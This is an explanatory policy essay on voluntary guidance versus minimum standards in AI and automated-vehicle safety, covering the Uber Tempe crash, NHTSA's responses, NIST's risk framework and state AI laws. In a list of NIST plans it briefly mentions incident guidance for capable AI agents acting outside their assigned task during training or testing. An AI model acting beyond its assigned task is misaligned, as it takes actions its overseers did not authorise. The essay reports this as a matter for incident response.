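# Minimum standards and voluntary guidance in AI safety governance

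## What a minimum standard is, and the argument against guidance without one

Governments, standards bodies and industry groups publish a great deal of safety advice for companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including lists of risks to consider, tests to run and records to keep. Most of this is voluntary guidance, which no law requires anyone to follow. A minimum standard is a stated level of practice or performance that a firm must meet. Much AI guidance sets no such level. Some people who work on AI policy argue that this lets a developer call almost anything it does adequate. Others reply that nobody yet knows enough to set a minimum, and that a premature rule could do more harm than good advice would.

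*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes a shift from general principles toward more specific rules, evaluations and commitments. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report* that most AI risk management was still voluntary, with only a few jurisdictions starting to write some practices into law. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) lists two examples of voluntary government guidance: the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Canada's code for advanced generative AI. Both are built around principles such as accountability and fairness. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, also write their own safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will find, measure and limit severe risks from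 their models. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025.

### The terms

Several other terms are common in this area, and a restaurant kitchen can illustrate each. A leaflet advising cooks to keep the refrigerator cold is guidance. A rule that the refrigerator may be no warmer than 5 °C is a minimum standard. A process requirement is a duty to do or document something, whatever the result. For example, a cook who must record the temperature twice a day complies even if the reading is 15 °C. A performance requirement is a duty to reach a measured result by any method, such as getting the middle of the chicken to 75 °C by the time it leaves the oven. Assessment is a judgement by someone outside the firm on whether its practice is good enough, as when a council inspector checks the refrigerator and decides whether the kitchen may stay open. A means of compliance is a method that a regulator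 accepts as one way, but not the only way, of meeting a legal requirement. The food authority might accept ninety minutes at a certain oven setting as satisfying the chicken rule. A legal defence, or safe harbour, protects a firm from liability if it followed a named standard or framework, so a customer who fell ill could not win damages from a restaurant that had followed the national hygiene code.

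The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter on high-hazard industries by the US scientific advisory body, defines a regulation as a "binding command, not a voluntary guideline". It divides regulations into those that command a means and those that command an end. This is close to the distinction between process and performance requirements, although its "means" also include installing a particular valve. Commands to use specific means are easy to check but less directly tied to the harm the regulation is meant to prevent. Commands to achieve an end are more directly tied to that harm and leave the firm free to find a cheaper method, but the result can be hard to measure. The two types can be hard to tell apart. In a 1988 case that the Mercatus Center quotes, a US court observed that requiring a driver to be able to see in the dark is not very different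 from requiring the car to have lights.

### Three separate questions

Discussions of AI safety rules often conflate three questions: whether the instrument is binding, whether it specifies what level is enough, and whether anyone assesses the result. The answer to one implies very little about the others.

A binding duty can lack a stated level. The US Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. It doesn't list which precautions would be sufficient, though one could read it as setting a level of zero. An inspector or a court has to decide what is sufficient in each case, often after someone is hurt. The National Academies chapter describes another type of duty without a level, known as management-based regulation. It requires a firm to analyse its risks, write a plan, carry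 it out and revise it, but sets no limit on the risk that remains, so a firm could presumably complete every step and still run a dangerous plant.

Voluntary guidance can contain exact numbers. The 2021 air quality guidelines from the World Health Organization (WHO) are not legally binding, but they give concentrations for six key pollutants. ISGlobal's *What are the WHO guidelines* reports that the figure for fine particles is an annual mean of 5 micrograms per cubic metre, down from 10 in the 2005 edition. ISGlobal based its original air pollution rankings on the older levels. The rankings were a kind of assessment, because an outsider compared real air with a stated figure, though ISGlobal cannot fine a city for failing.

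Guidance can also work alongside law. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE, 2024), issues voluntary guidance and tells firms that following it will normally be enough to comply with the law. Its Approved Codes of Practice carry more legal weight. A firm that follows a code has done enough on the matters the code covers. It may use another method, but if it is then prosecuted, it must show that it complied with the law in some other way or the court will find it at fault. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, does something similar. One of its circulars on small aircraft describes "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of meeting a particular regulation. In these arrangements, "we follow the guidance" has a definite meaning because the regulator has declared the guidance sufficient to meet a legal duty.

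### The argument in four premises

The case against guidance without a minimum concerns documents that have no such duty underneath. It runs as follows.

1. The guidance lists topics to address and states no level of care that is sufficient.
2. Nobody with authority assesses whether a developer's practice is adequate.
3. A developer that announces "we follow the guidance" earns credit for it, whatever level of care lies behind the words.
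4. Doing less is cheaper than doing more.

Without a minimum standard, a developer can treat the least demanding reading of voluntary guidance as adequate. The US National Transportation Safety Board made a similar complaint about automated driving in its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), writing that voluntary guidance showed "a willingness to let manufacturers and operational entities define safety".

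The argument needs both premise 1 and premise 2. If the guidance contained a number, an outsider could compare a firm's practice with it even without an official assessor. If there were an assessor but no number, the assessor's decisions would gradually set a minimum, case by case. The NTSB expected evaluations of developers' safety reports to establish a minimum in this way.

Both premises describe much of the AI field. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) examined the pledges AI companies made at the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit, along with three companies' own safety policies. It found that the companies define what safety means, evaluate themselves against their own standards and interpret the results. Bengio and colleagues add that company frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, which are used in aviation and nuclear power, and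 that outside checks on compliance are still limited.

Premise 3 is harder to establish. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, observes that companies make bold commitments while the public is watching and quietly retreat from them later. That suggests companies benefit from the announcement itself. But Wildeford also thinks that backsliding can provoke public outrage and government action, at least where people pay attention. And if customers or journalists can tell a careful developer from a careless one, an announcement alone will earn little credit. How much it earns is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between a consumer reading a headline and a bank negotiating a contract.

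The support for premise 4 comes mostly from economics. Bengio and colleagues point out that many of the harms from AI fall on people who are neither the developer nor its customers. The developer therefore doesn't pay for much of the damage. A company that holds back a model for more testing may also lose business to a competitor that does not.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion is only about what a developer *can* do. In practice, some may exceed the least demanding reading because their staff insist on it, or because they fear a scandal, a lawsuit or a harsher law. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites the view that the high cost of pausing development gives companies strong reasons for superficial compliance, but those reasons alone don't show that any company has complied superficially. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite found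 that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, which fits neither the view that voluntary promises are empty nor the view that they suffice. To show that the lack of a minimum lowers practice, one would want evidence that firms under guidance alone do less than comparable firms under a minimum, or that the same firms change their practice when a minimum is introduced.

### A worked example

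An example with invented numbers shows how the incentives work and what a minimum standard would have to do. A firm can choose one of three levels of care, which cost it $1 million, $5 million and $20 million. Accidents then cost society an average of $60 million, $30 million and $10 million respectively. The firm bears a tenth of that loss, through lawsuits and lost customers, and other people bear the rest.

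| Level of care | Cost of care | Society's expected loss | Firm's share of the loss | Firm's total | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 60 | 6 | 7 | 61 |
| Middle | 5 | 30 | 3 | 8 | 35 |
| High | 20 | 10 | 1 | 21 | 30 |

The firm compares its own totals and picks the low level, at 7, which is the worst of the three for society. Guidance that lists accident prevention as a topic doesn't change this choice, because every row of the table is a way of addressing accident prevention. The credit in premise 3 doesn't change it either if the firm earns the same credit at every level, because the credit then has no effect on the comparison.

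Suppose a regulator sets the minimum at the middle level. Society's total falls from 61 to 35. The minimum rules out the worst choice but does not achieve the best one. The regulator might have aimed for the high level if it had known the figures in the table, but regulators seldom have such figures. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), regulation fails to reduce risk by the appropriate amount because the regulator lacks knowledge. Another worry is that firms that would have done more will stop at the minimum.

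Ignoring the minimum saves the firm 1, the difference between 8 and 7, so the firm will comply only if the expected penalty (the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it) exceeds 1. A fine of 10 is too small if the regulator catches one offender in twenty, because the expected penalty is then 0.5. If the regulator catches one in five, the expected penalty is 2 and the firm complies. A minimum at the high level would need an expected penalty above 14.

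Liability could also lead the firm to choose more safety, even with no minimum. If it had to bear a little over 13 percent of society's loss instead of 10, the middle level would become its cheapest choice. Above 75 percent, it would choose the high level. The share can stay low partly because firms may be unable to pay for all the harm they do and victims may never sue, two of the factors in Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Harm from AI is also hard to trace to a particular design choice, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

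Assuming a single firm is also a simplification, because usually one company trains a general model and others adapt it into products. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model this as a game between a developer and an adapter. The developer first brings the technology to some level of safety, the adapter then raises it further, and they share revenue that grows with the final level of safety. Their main finding is that a weak minimum standard for the adapter alone can make the product less safe.

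Small numbers in the simplest version of their formulas show why. Let revenue be 4 per unit of safety, split evenly, and let each side's cost be the square of the safety it adds. With no rule, each side adds 1, the product reaches 2, and each earns 3. Now the law requires the adapter's finished product to reach 1.8, which looks harmless because the market already delivers more. But the developer now does best by adding nothing. It earns 3.6, the adapter has to supply the whole 1.8 and earns only 0.36, and safety has fallen from 2 to 1.8. Minimums on both companies can reverse this. If the developer must reach 1.1 and the finished product 2.2, safety rises and each side earns about 3.2, because each benefits from the other's extra effort and can now count on it. (This arithmetic keeps the split fixed; in the full model the two sides bargain over it.)

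The backfiring may result from how the model is built. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, lets several adapters compete, uses a different account of how safety spending reduces accidents, and finds no such effect. In this model, an enforced minimum on either the provider or the adapters raises safety spending, though a strict one cuts profits and may drive the model provider out of the market. Tsoy's results also qualify premise 4, since competing adapters generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. The upstream provider, however, may spend too little, because it does not collect the full value of the safety it creates. Tsoy's model covers lower-impact errors such as toxic output or unqualified advice, not catastrophes. Both models assume that the authorities enforce the minimum, so neither covers the case where the expected penalty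 is 0.5.

### The case for starting with voluntary measures

A regulator setting a minimum standard needs some idea of which precautions work, and for many AI risks little is known about that. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) says it is often uncertain how well current safeguards prevent harm, partly because developers build and release models too quickly for anyone to test the safeguards under realistic conditions. The US road safety agency, NHTSA (2020), gave a similar reason for holding back on automated driving, saying it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate their safety information.

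Lawmakers also struggle to keep pace with AI, because major legislation takes years while the best models improve from month to month. For example, some current rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, but developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more computing power when it answers. The 2026 edition of the safety report calls the general problem an evidence dilemma, in which governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

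Voluntary measures offer a way to learn in the meantime. Wildeford compares them to early aviation, where practices that airlines adopted through their industry associations later became the foundation for federal rules. Voluntary measures can also acquire legal force without a new statute. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the firm met the standard of care, the level of caution it expects of a reasonable firm, and it often looks at what similar firms do. Skipping a safety practice that has become common in the industry can therefore count against a company. There is some evidence that voluntary trials in AI lead to law. Companies' safety frameworks rest on "if-then" commitments, which specify the precautions a company will take if a model turns out to have a given dangerous ability. Karnofsky proposed that such commitments could serve as prototypes for regulation, and according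 to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, they have since informed binding rules in the EU, California and New York.

Wildeford does not think that this path is enough on its own. A company can withdraw from a voluntary commitment at any time. Each company gains by cutting corners while the others do not, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did. Aviation also had decades to learn from its accidents, whereas a sufficiently bad AI accident might leave no chance to correct the rules afterwards.

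Ignorance about details is a reason to leave open, for a while, the level a standard requires, but not obviously a reason to make the duty optional or leave developers' practice unassessed. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) accept nearly all of the argument from the field's immaturity: the risks are poorly understood, many safety practices are new, and developers are best placed to improve them. Specific rules would give developers more certainty and be easier to enforce, but could quickly go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The paper still recommends mandatory high-level principles now rather than voluntary guidance, with regulators and third parties watching closely how developers comply, and a move toward more specific rules over time.

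Their proposal depends on regulators being better at judging whether a company's practice is adequate than at writing detailed rules. That seems plausible, since finding fault with a safety plan is usually easier than drafting one for a whole industry. But Schuett and colleagues also assume that regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information, which may make it hard for them to judge a plan too. Schuett and colleagues therefore treat building up regulators' capacity as urgent.

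## Automated driving in the United States: guidance with no assessment

In the United States, the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, sets safety standards for vehicles, while the states license drivers and regulate how vehicles operate on their roads. Manufacturers certify for themselves that a new model meets the federal standards, and NHTSA can pursue a recall if a defect appears later. By contrast, an aircraft cannot carry passengers until the FAA has approved its design. NHTSA has never set a standard for how well a computer must drive, and has instead published advice since 2016.

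### The 2017 guidance

The best-known version, from September 2017, is the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*. It covers systems that take over the whole task of driving, at least for part of a journey, and lists twelve areas for developers to consider:

- system safety
- the conditions in which the developer intends the system to operate
- detecting and responding to objects and events
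- falling back to a safe state when something fails
- validation methods
- the interface between the vehicle and people
- cybersecurity
- protection of people in a crash
- behaviour after a crash
- data recording
- consumer education and training
- federal, state and local laws

Most of the advice is about having a process. For example, NHTSA encourages developers to document how they test a system's ability to detect pedestrians, but it doesn't say what detection rate, distance or number of test miles would be enough. NHTSA explains that the technology was changing quickly and that "no single standard exists" for measuring how a developer handles each area. Some of the advice is very tentative, such as that developers should consider whether it is reasonable and appropriate to monitor the attention of a person who might have to take over.

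NHTSA also invited developers to publish a voluntary safety self-assessment. For each of the twelve areas, a developer would state that it had considered the area or that the area did not apply to its product. NHTSA wanted concise information rather than a full account of the developer's work. It would not approve or reject the assessments, and a developer that published nothing could keep testing. The department strongly encouraged states not to write the guidance into law, because conflicting state rules could slow deployment.

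So the guidance stated no level of safety and had no assessor. Existing law still applied, and NHTSA kept its power to act against unsafe defects in any vehicle, including automated ones. But it did not connect the guidance to that power the way Britain's workplace regulator connects its codes of practice to workplace law.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own driving system, and an employee, the operator, sat behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot issue rules, spent 20 months on the case before publishing *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled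 by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It identified the imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the system to delay braking for one second in such emergencies, to avoid violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. The system did not alert the operator when this pause began. By the end of the pause, the car could not have stopped in time within Uber's braking limits, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard merely to soften a collision. The system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

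The Volvo came with factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled both whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with the factory system switched on and its sensors working ideally. The car avoided her in 17 and struck her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB later pointed out that disabling the system broke no federal standard, because none required a minimum level of collision avoidance.

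That left the operator as the main protection. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one about five months earlier. It had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers. The division employed more than 1,000 people but had no corporate safety plan or safety department. Its head of operations was also its safety manager and had no experience in safety management.

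Uber changed most of this within nine months. It altered its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, removed the one-second pause, put a second person back in the car and installed cameras that sound a chime when the operator looks away. These precautions were evidently feasible, but Uber also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph, and the new braking rules might have produced more false alarms at the old speed.

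The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transportation department. It did not list the federal guidance as a cause or contributing factor, but one board member, Bruce Landsberg, criticised NHTSA in a separate statement for relying on advice that companies could choose not to adopt.

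The crash is weak evidence that voluntary guidance lowers safety. The guidance was only six months old, and Uber did not publish a self-assessment until November 2018, so it was not using one to deflect scrutiny. A single crash also allows no comparison with developers under stricter rules, where an operator might also have watched television. The investigation did establish that a company could test on public roads without a safety plan and that no official was responsible for noticing. Arizona did not require developers to submit an application if a person was in the car, and NHTSA did not require a report.

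### What developers filed

The self-assessments are better evidence about the guidance itself. By the time of the NTSB report in November 2019, 16 developers had filed one, while 62 held permits to test in California with an operator in the car. The two groups differ somewhat, since a company could file without testing in California. FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety* reports a more direct comparison that Ensar Becic, a project manager at the NTSB, made in 2020. Of 66 companies with California permits, 23 had filed, or about 35 percent.

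The filings also varied considerably in detail and in the topics they discussed, although every developer had the same list of twelve areas. Becic called some detailed and technical, "while some are marketing brochures". The NTSB said the filings varied because filing was voluntary, the guidance was cursory and nobody assessed the reports.

This gives some support to the idea that a developer can earn credit for following guidance regardless of how careful the developer is. Either a brochure or a technical report could satisfy the invitation, and NHTSA listed the filings on its website without grading them. It is unclear how much credit the brochures earned. Becic could tell them apart from technical reports, but a member of the public deciding whether to ride in a driverless car might not be able to.

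In 2020 NHTSA launched another voluntary scheme, for developers to share information about their road tests, with much the same result. The NTSB complained that developers largely ignored the instructions because NHTSA did not evaluate their answers, and that their reports generally contained no useful technical or safety information. This is weaker evidence than the figures for the self-assessments, because the NTSB gave no count and was arguing for its own recommendations at the time.

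Pennsylvania kept the process voluntary but had state officials assess applications. Its transportation department published testing guidance in July 2018, partly in response to the Tempe crash, and invited developers to apply for a permit they did not legally need. According to the NTSB, all six developers testing in the state applied, and each had to supply more documents or explanations before officials approved it. The department thought companies wanted the permit because it showed that the state approved of their testing.

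Six companies is a small number, and Pennsylvania's guidance was also more specific than NHTSA's. For example, a developer that wanted to test above 25 mph needed either a second person in the front seat or enhanced training for a single operator. The effect of the assessor is therefore hard to separate from the effect of clearer instructions. Still, the case suggests that companies may submit to review voluntarily if approval is worth having. NHTSA offered no approval, so a developer had less to gain from a thorough report.

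### The two recommendations

The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require a self-assessment from anyone testing, or intending to test, a developmental driving system on public roads (H-19-47). It also recommended that NHTSA continually evaluate these self-assessments and determine whether each plan included appropriate safeguards, such as adequate monitoring of the operator (H-19-48).

The NTSB reasoned that mandatory, evaluated reports would provide "a uniform, minimal level of assessment". States could then draw on NHTSA's judgement when deciding whether to allow a company on their roads. In June 2019, 21 states had no rules on testing automated vehicles, so they had little else on which to base that decision. The NTSB wanted officials to judge whether a developer's approach met the minimal intent of the twelve areas, and did not ask for a maximum crash rate or any other numerical limit.

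### NHTSA's reply

NHTSA replied in March 2020 that developers had no agreed way to evaluate such reports. It was working with them on "objective and practicable" ways to evaluate automated driving. In the meantime, it considered voluntary disclosure the best and quickest route to transparency and safety, and it did not believe that requiring reports would be appropriate "at this time". It would reconsider the recommendations when there was greater understanding and consensus. NHTSA asked the NTSB to class this response as acceptable, but the NTSB classed it as unacceptable.

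NHTSA had some grounds for caution. Federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be practicable and stated in objective terms, so a standard based on an official's overall impression might not survive a legal challenge. A badly chosen measure can also do harm. California required developers to report each year how often their systems disengaged and handed control back to a human. Critics cited by the NTSB pointed out that a developer could improve its figures by making the system slower to disengage, which might make testing more dangerous.

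But these points concern how to grade reports, and NHTSA could have required reports without grading them. It would then have had one from every developer, and comparing them could have helped it learn what good practice looked like. NHTSA also treated agreement among developers as a sign that the field was ready for a rule. That gives developers some control over when regulation starts, since they can delay it by continuing to disagree.

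The NTSB argued that the reports should be evaluated because reviewers can judge a safety plan as a whole, even without metrics. It accepted that a standard measure of how well a system perceives its surroundings would be difficult to develop, so it said reviewers should consider all the relevant safety areas together.

Uber's practices before the crash are a reasonable test of this argument. An official who read an honest account of them in early 2018 would have learned that Uber had no safety plan, relied on a single operator whom supervisors rarely checked, and had disabled the factory emergency braking without fully replacing it. No metric is needed to see a problem with that combination. The official would probably have missed the flaw in how the software tracked people, which investigators reconstructed from the car's data. But fixing the supervision of the operator might have been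 enough, because the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

Judging plans as a whole has disadvantages too. Two reviewers may disagree, and a developer cannot be sure in advance what will pass. A company may also submit a good plan and not follow it. Uber had a written ban on phones and a drug-testing policy, but it rarely checked for phone use and tested for drugs only sporadically. Regulators would therefore need to do some inspection as well as review documents. The NTSB also acknowledged that no comprehensive study had measured whether state rules made testing safer. Its argument shows that NHTSA could have evaluated plans in 2020, but nobody knows how many crashes this would have prevented.

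### The position in late 2026

Neither recommendation has a closing date in the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, although several others from the same investigations do. NHTSA did introduce one binding duty in June 2021, when it ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Crash reports record actual harm, which a self-assessment may omit. But they come too late to prevent the crashes they describe, and they don't give a crash rate without data on how far the cars have driven.

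NHTSA has now started work on a measurable standard. In July 2026 its head, Jonathan Morrison, described plans to identify "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles (driving skills such as keeping in lane and responding to other vehicles), with tests to measure them. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), Morrison wants a manufacturer to be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle passes. NHTSA will begin by asking for public comment and aims to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

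If it succeeds, the objection that no agreed measure exists, though once true, will no longer hold, as NHTSA said might happen. But that could come almost nine years after NHTSA replied to the NTSB. The idea of behavioural competencies predates 2020. The U.S. Department of Transportation's 2017 guidance mentioned a minimum set that researchers in California had drawn up, but the department expected the full set to vary with each system and where it operated.

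Automated cars have moved from testing to carrying paying passengers. Claims Journal reports that Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Morrison also told developers to stop their cars from getting in the way of emergency crews. The 2017 guidance had listed temporary work zones and emergency vehicles among the situations a system should be able to handle, but it left developers to decide how well. A minimum standard might not have prevented these failures, but it could have required developers to test their cars in both situations before putting them into service.

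Most of the other recent federal proposals would remove requirements that assume a human driver. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* describes a later proposal that would do the same for manual turn signals. That proposal would also set a colour and mounting positions for optional lamps that show when a car is driving itself.

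Congress has considered a broader law, the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). It would require manufacturers to produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Under the January draft, manufacturers would submit the safety case to NHTSA but could certify it themselves, according to a legal analysis that Smart Cities Dive reports. This would largely meet the NTSB's request for mandatory reports, but it is less clear that it would meet the request that NHTSA evaluate them. The bill would also create a national collection of crash and mileage data, according to PolicySoup's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). That would make crash rates easier to calculate.

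The bill would also override state restrictions, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* (2026). Testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, Brooks (2026) expressed "grave concerns" about this extension of federal authority. If the override covered testing permits, it could replace state reviews, which now provide some outside assessment, with self-certification. A House subcommittee approved the bill 12 to 11 on 10 February 2026, the last action listed by Congress Docket (2026). The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

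For now, the rules depend on the state. More than half of the states have laws on automated vehicles. Land Line's *Autonomous trucks are hitting the road. Are the laws ready?* reported in November 2026 that some of these laws were strict while others offered few protections, and that federal regulators had still not set clear national safety rules. Ohio, where driverless cars have yet to arrive, is considering a bill that would require them to pull over or stop safely if the driving system fails. It would also require ride companies to carry $1 million of insurance, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio lawmakers push to get ahead of driverless car regulations*. The safe-stop rule would make one of the twelve areas in the 2017 federal guidance a legal requirement, which the guidance had urged states not to do.

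## The NIST framework and laws that accept it as a defence

NHTSA's advice on automated driving never acquired much legal force. Like that advice, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the main American guidance on AI in general, does not specify how safe a system must be, but two states have written it into law as part of a legal defence. NIST published it on 26 January 2023, after a public request for information, several drafts and a series of workshops. NIST is a measurement and standards institute, not a regulator, and does not enforce the framework.

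### How the framework works

The framework sorts its advice under four functions, which AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* summarises as governing, mapping, measuring and managing. Suppose a company sells an AI assistant that gives advice on home canning, where a wrong answer can cause botulism. Under "govern", the company decides who is responsible for such risks and writes its policies. Under "map", it works out who will use the assistant and what could go wrong. Under "measure", it tests how often the assistant gives dangerous advice, and under "manage", it decides which problems to fix first and what to do about the rest. The framework divides each function into categories and subcategories, which describe more specific outcomes.

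An organisation adapts the framework by building a profile, which NIST describes as a version for one setting, based on the user's requirements, risk tolerance and resources. The canning company might write one profile of its current practice and another of its target, then work to close the gap. NIST also writes profiles for whole classes of technology. Its generative AI profile, from July 2024, covers the risks specific to systems that produce text, images and other content, and proposes actions that organisations can choose from according to their goals and priorities.

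Risk tolerance is the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its objectives. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the first section of the framework, explains that the framework can help an organisation rank its risks but "does not prescribe risk tolerance". If a law or an industry rule sets a limit, the organisation should follow it. Otherwise it "should define reasonable risk tolerance" for itself. NIST expects risk tolerances to differ because organisations have different priorities and resources.

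NIST had reasons for not setting an acceptable level of risk. There was no consensus on how to measure AI risks reliably, and companies can game a crude measure. The acceptable level also depends heavily on the use, since a bad film recommendation matters less than bad advice about botulism. NIST accepts that in some settings nobody may yet be able to specify a level, and that the framework may not be readily applicable there.

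One passage comes closer to a minimum standard. If a system's risks are unacceptable, for example because it is already doing severe harm or because catastrophic risks are "present", NIST advises the organisation to halt work on the system and withdraw it safely until the organisation can control those risks. An outsider could often tell whether a system was doing severe harm, but would find it much harder to tell whether a catastrophic risk was "present", because NIST doesn't say how likely the catastrophe has to be and leaves the judgement to the developer.

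### Two firms and one subcategory

Under the subcategory GOVERN 1.3, organizations should have procedures to determine "the needed level of risk management activities based on the organization's risk tolerance" (quoted in Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*). Two companies that sell canning assistants could adopt the same procedure, testing enough answers before each release to be 95 percent confident that the rate of dangerous ones is within their tolerance, even if one company tolerates one dangerous answer in 10,000 and the other tolerates one in 100.

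If the testers find no dangerous answers, the number of tests needed is roughly three divided by the tolerated rate. (With a true rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no dangerous answers in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*p*.) The first company has to check about 30,000 answers and the second about 300. If each assistant answers a million questions a month, the first could give up to 100 dangerous answers and stay within its tolerance, while the second could give up to 10,000.

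Both companies satisfy the wording of GOVERN 1.3. The second has a written procedure that bases the amount of testing on its risk tolerance, as the subcategory describes. Most people would probably say that one in 100 is not a "reasonable" tolerance for food poisoning. But the framework gives no figure for what is reasonable, and the company doesn't need NIST's approval to say it follows the framework.

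NIST acknowledges that using the framework alone will not give an organisation the accountability, suitable culture and right incentives it needs to manage risk effectively. The framework may still be useful to a company that wants to be careful and doesn't know where to start. The first company could have used it to discover that it had no testing procedure.

### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to revise the framework. RiskTemplate's *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), an article on a compliance website, reports that the revision removes certain language and keeps the four functions. No finished version had appeared by March 2026, and in mid-2026 NIST still described version 1.0 as "being revised".

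Meanwhile NIST has produced or planned a good deal of related guidance, most of which also leaves the level to the user:

- A draft profile on AI and cybersecurity, open for comment until the end of January 2026, describes outcomes that Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* calls flexible enough for both mature and new security programmes.
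- In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, which will set out practices for operators "to consider".
- In August it published a draft method for evaluating AI systems. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the method helps organisations build their own evaluations in place of "one-size-fits-all tests".
- NIST also plans guidance on AI incidents, including voluntary principles for cases where a capable agent acts outside its assigned task during training or testing, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports.

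The evaluation method could eventually make a minimum easier to set, but if every organisation designs its own tests, the results will be hard to compare.

### Colorado's defence, which never took effect

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was the first comprehensive AI law passed by a state. It covered AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. Developers and deployers (the companies that use the systems) had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by these systems. The Act used NIST's framework in two ways.

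A deployer had to run a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of NIST's framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or another recognised framework. If it did so and met its other duties, such as yearly impact assessments, the law presumed that it had used reasonable care. The attorney general could still try to rebut that presumption by proving that the deployer had been careless.

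The Act also gave a company that had broken it a complete defence if the company met two conditions. It had to discover and cure the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and it had to be "otherwise in compliance with" the latest version of NIST's framework and the ISO standard. Another recognised framework counted only if its standards were "substantially equivalent to or more stringent than the requirements of this Part 17", meaning the Act itself. The company bore the burden of proof.

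This wording would have made it hard for a company to rely on a lenient framework, because the company would have had to show that the framework was at least about as strict as the Act. But the defence named NIST's framework without requiring the company to show this. A company with a very high risk tolerance could have argued that it complied with NIST's framework as written, and the attorney general or a court would have had to decide whether that was enough.

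Colorado's legislators postponed the start date of the 2024 Act from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The AI company xAI then sued to block the law, and the attorney general agreed to delay enforcing it. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, so the 2024 Act will never take effect, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

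The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies from 1 January 2027, though xAI's lawsuit could delay it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) describes how legislators dropped the duty of care, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments after companies complained about the burden. Companies must instead tell people when AI materially influences an important decision about them, explain bad outcomes, and offer human review where commercially reasonable. The new Act also removes the defence based on NIST's framework, and complying with the Act is expressly no defence to a claim under any other law.

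### The Texas clause

Texas's AI law has been in force since 1 January 2026. A federal executive order of December 2025 set up a process for challenging state AI laws, but according to a March 2026 analysis on Mondaq, the Texas law stays enforceable unless a court intervenes.

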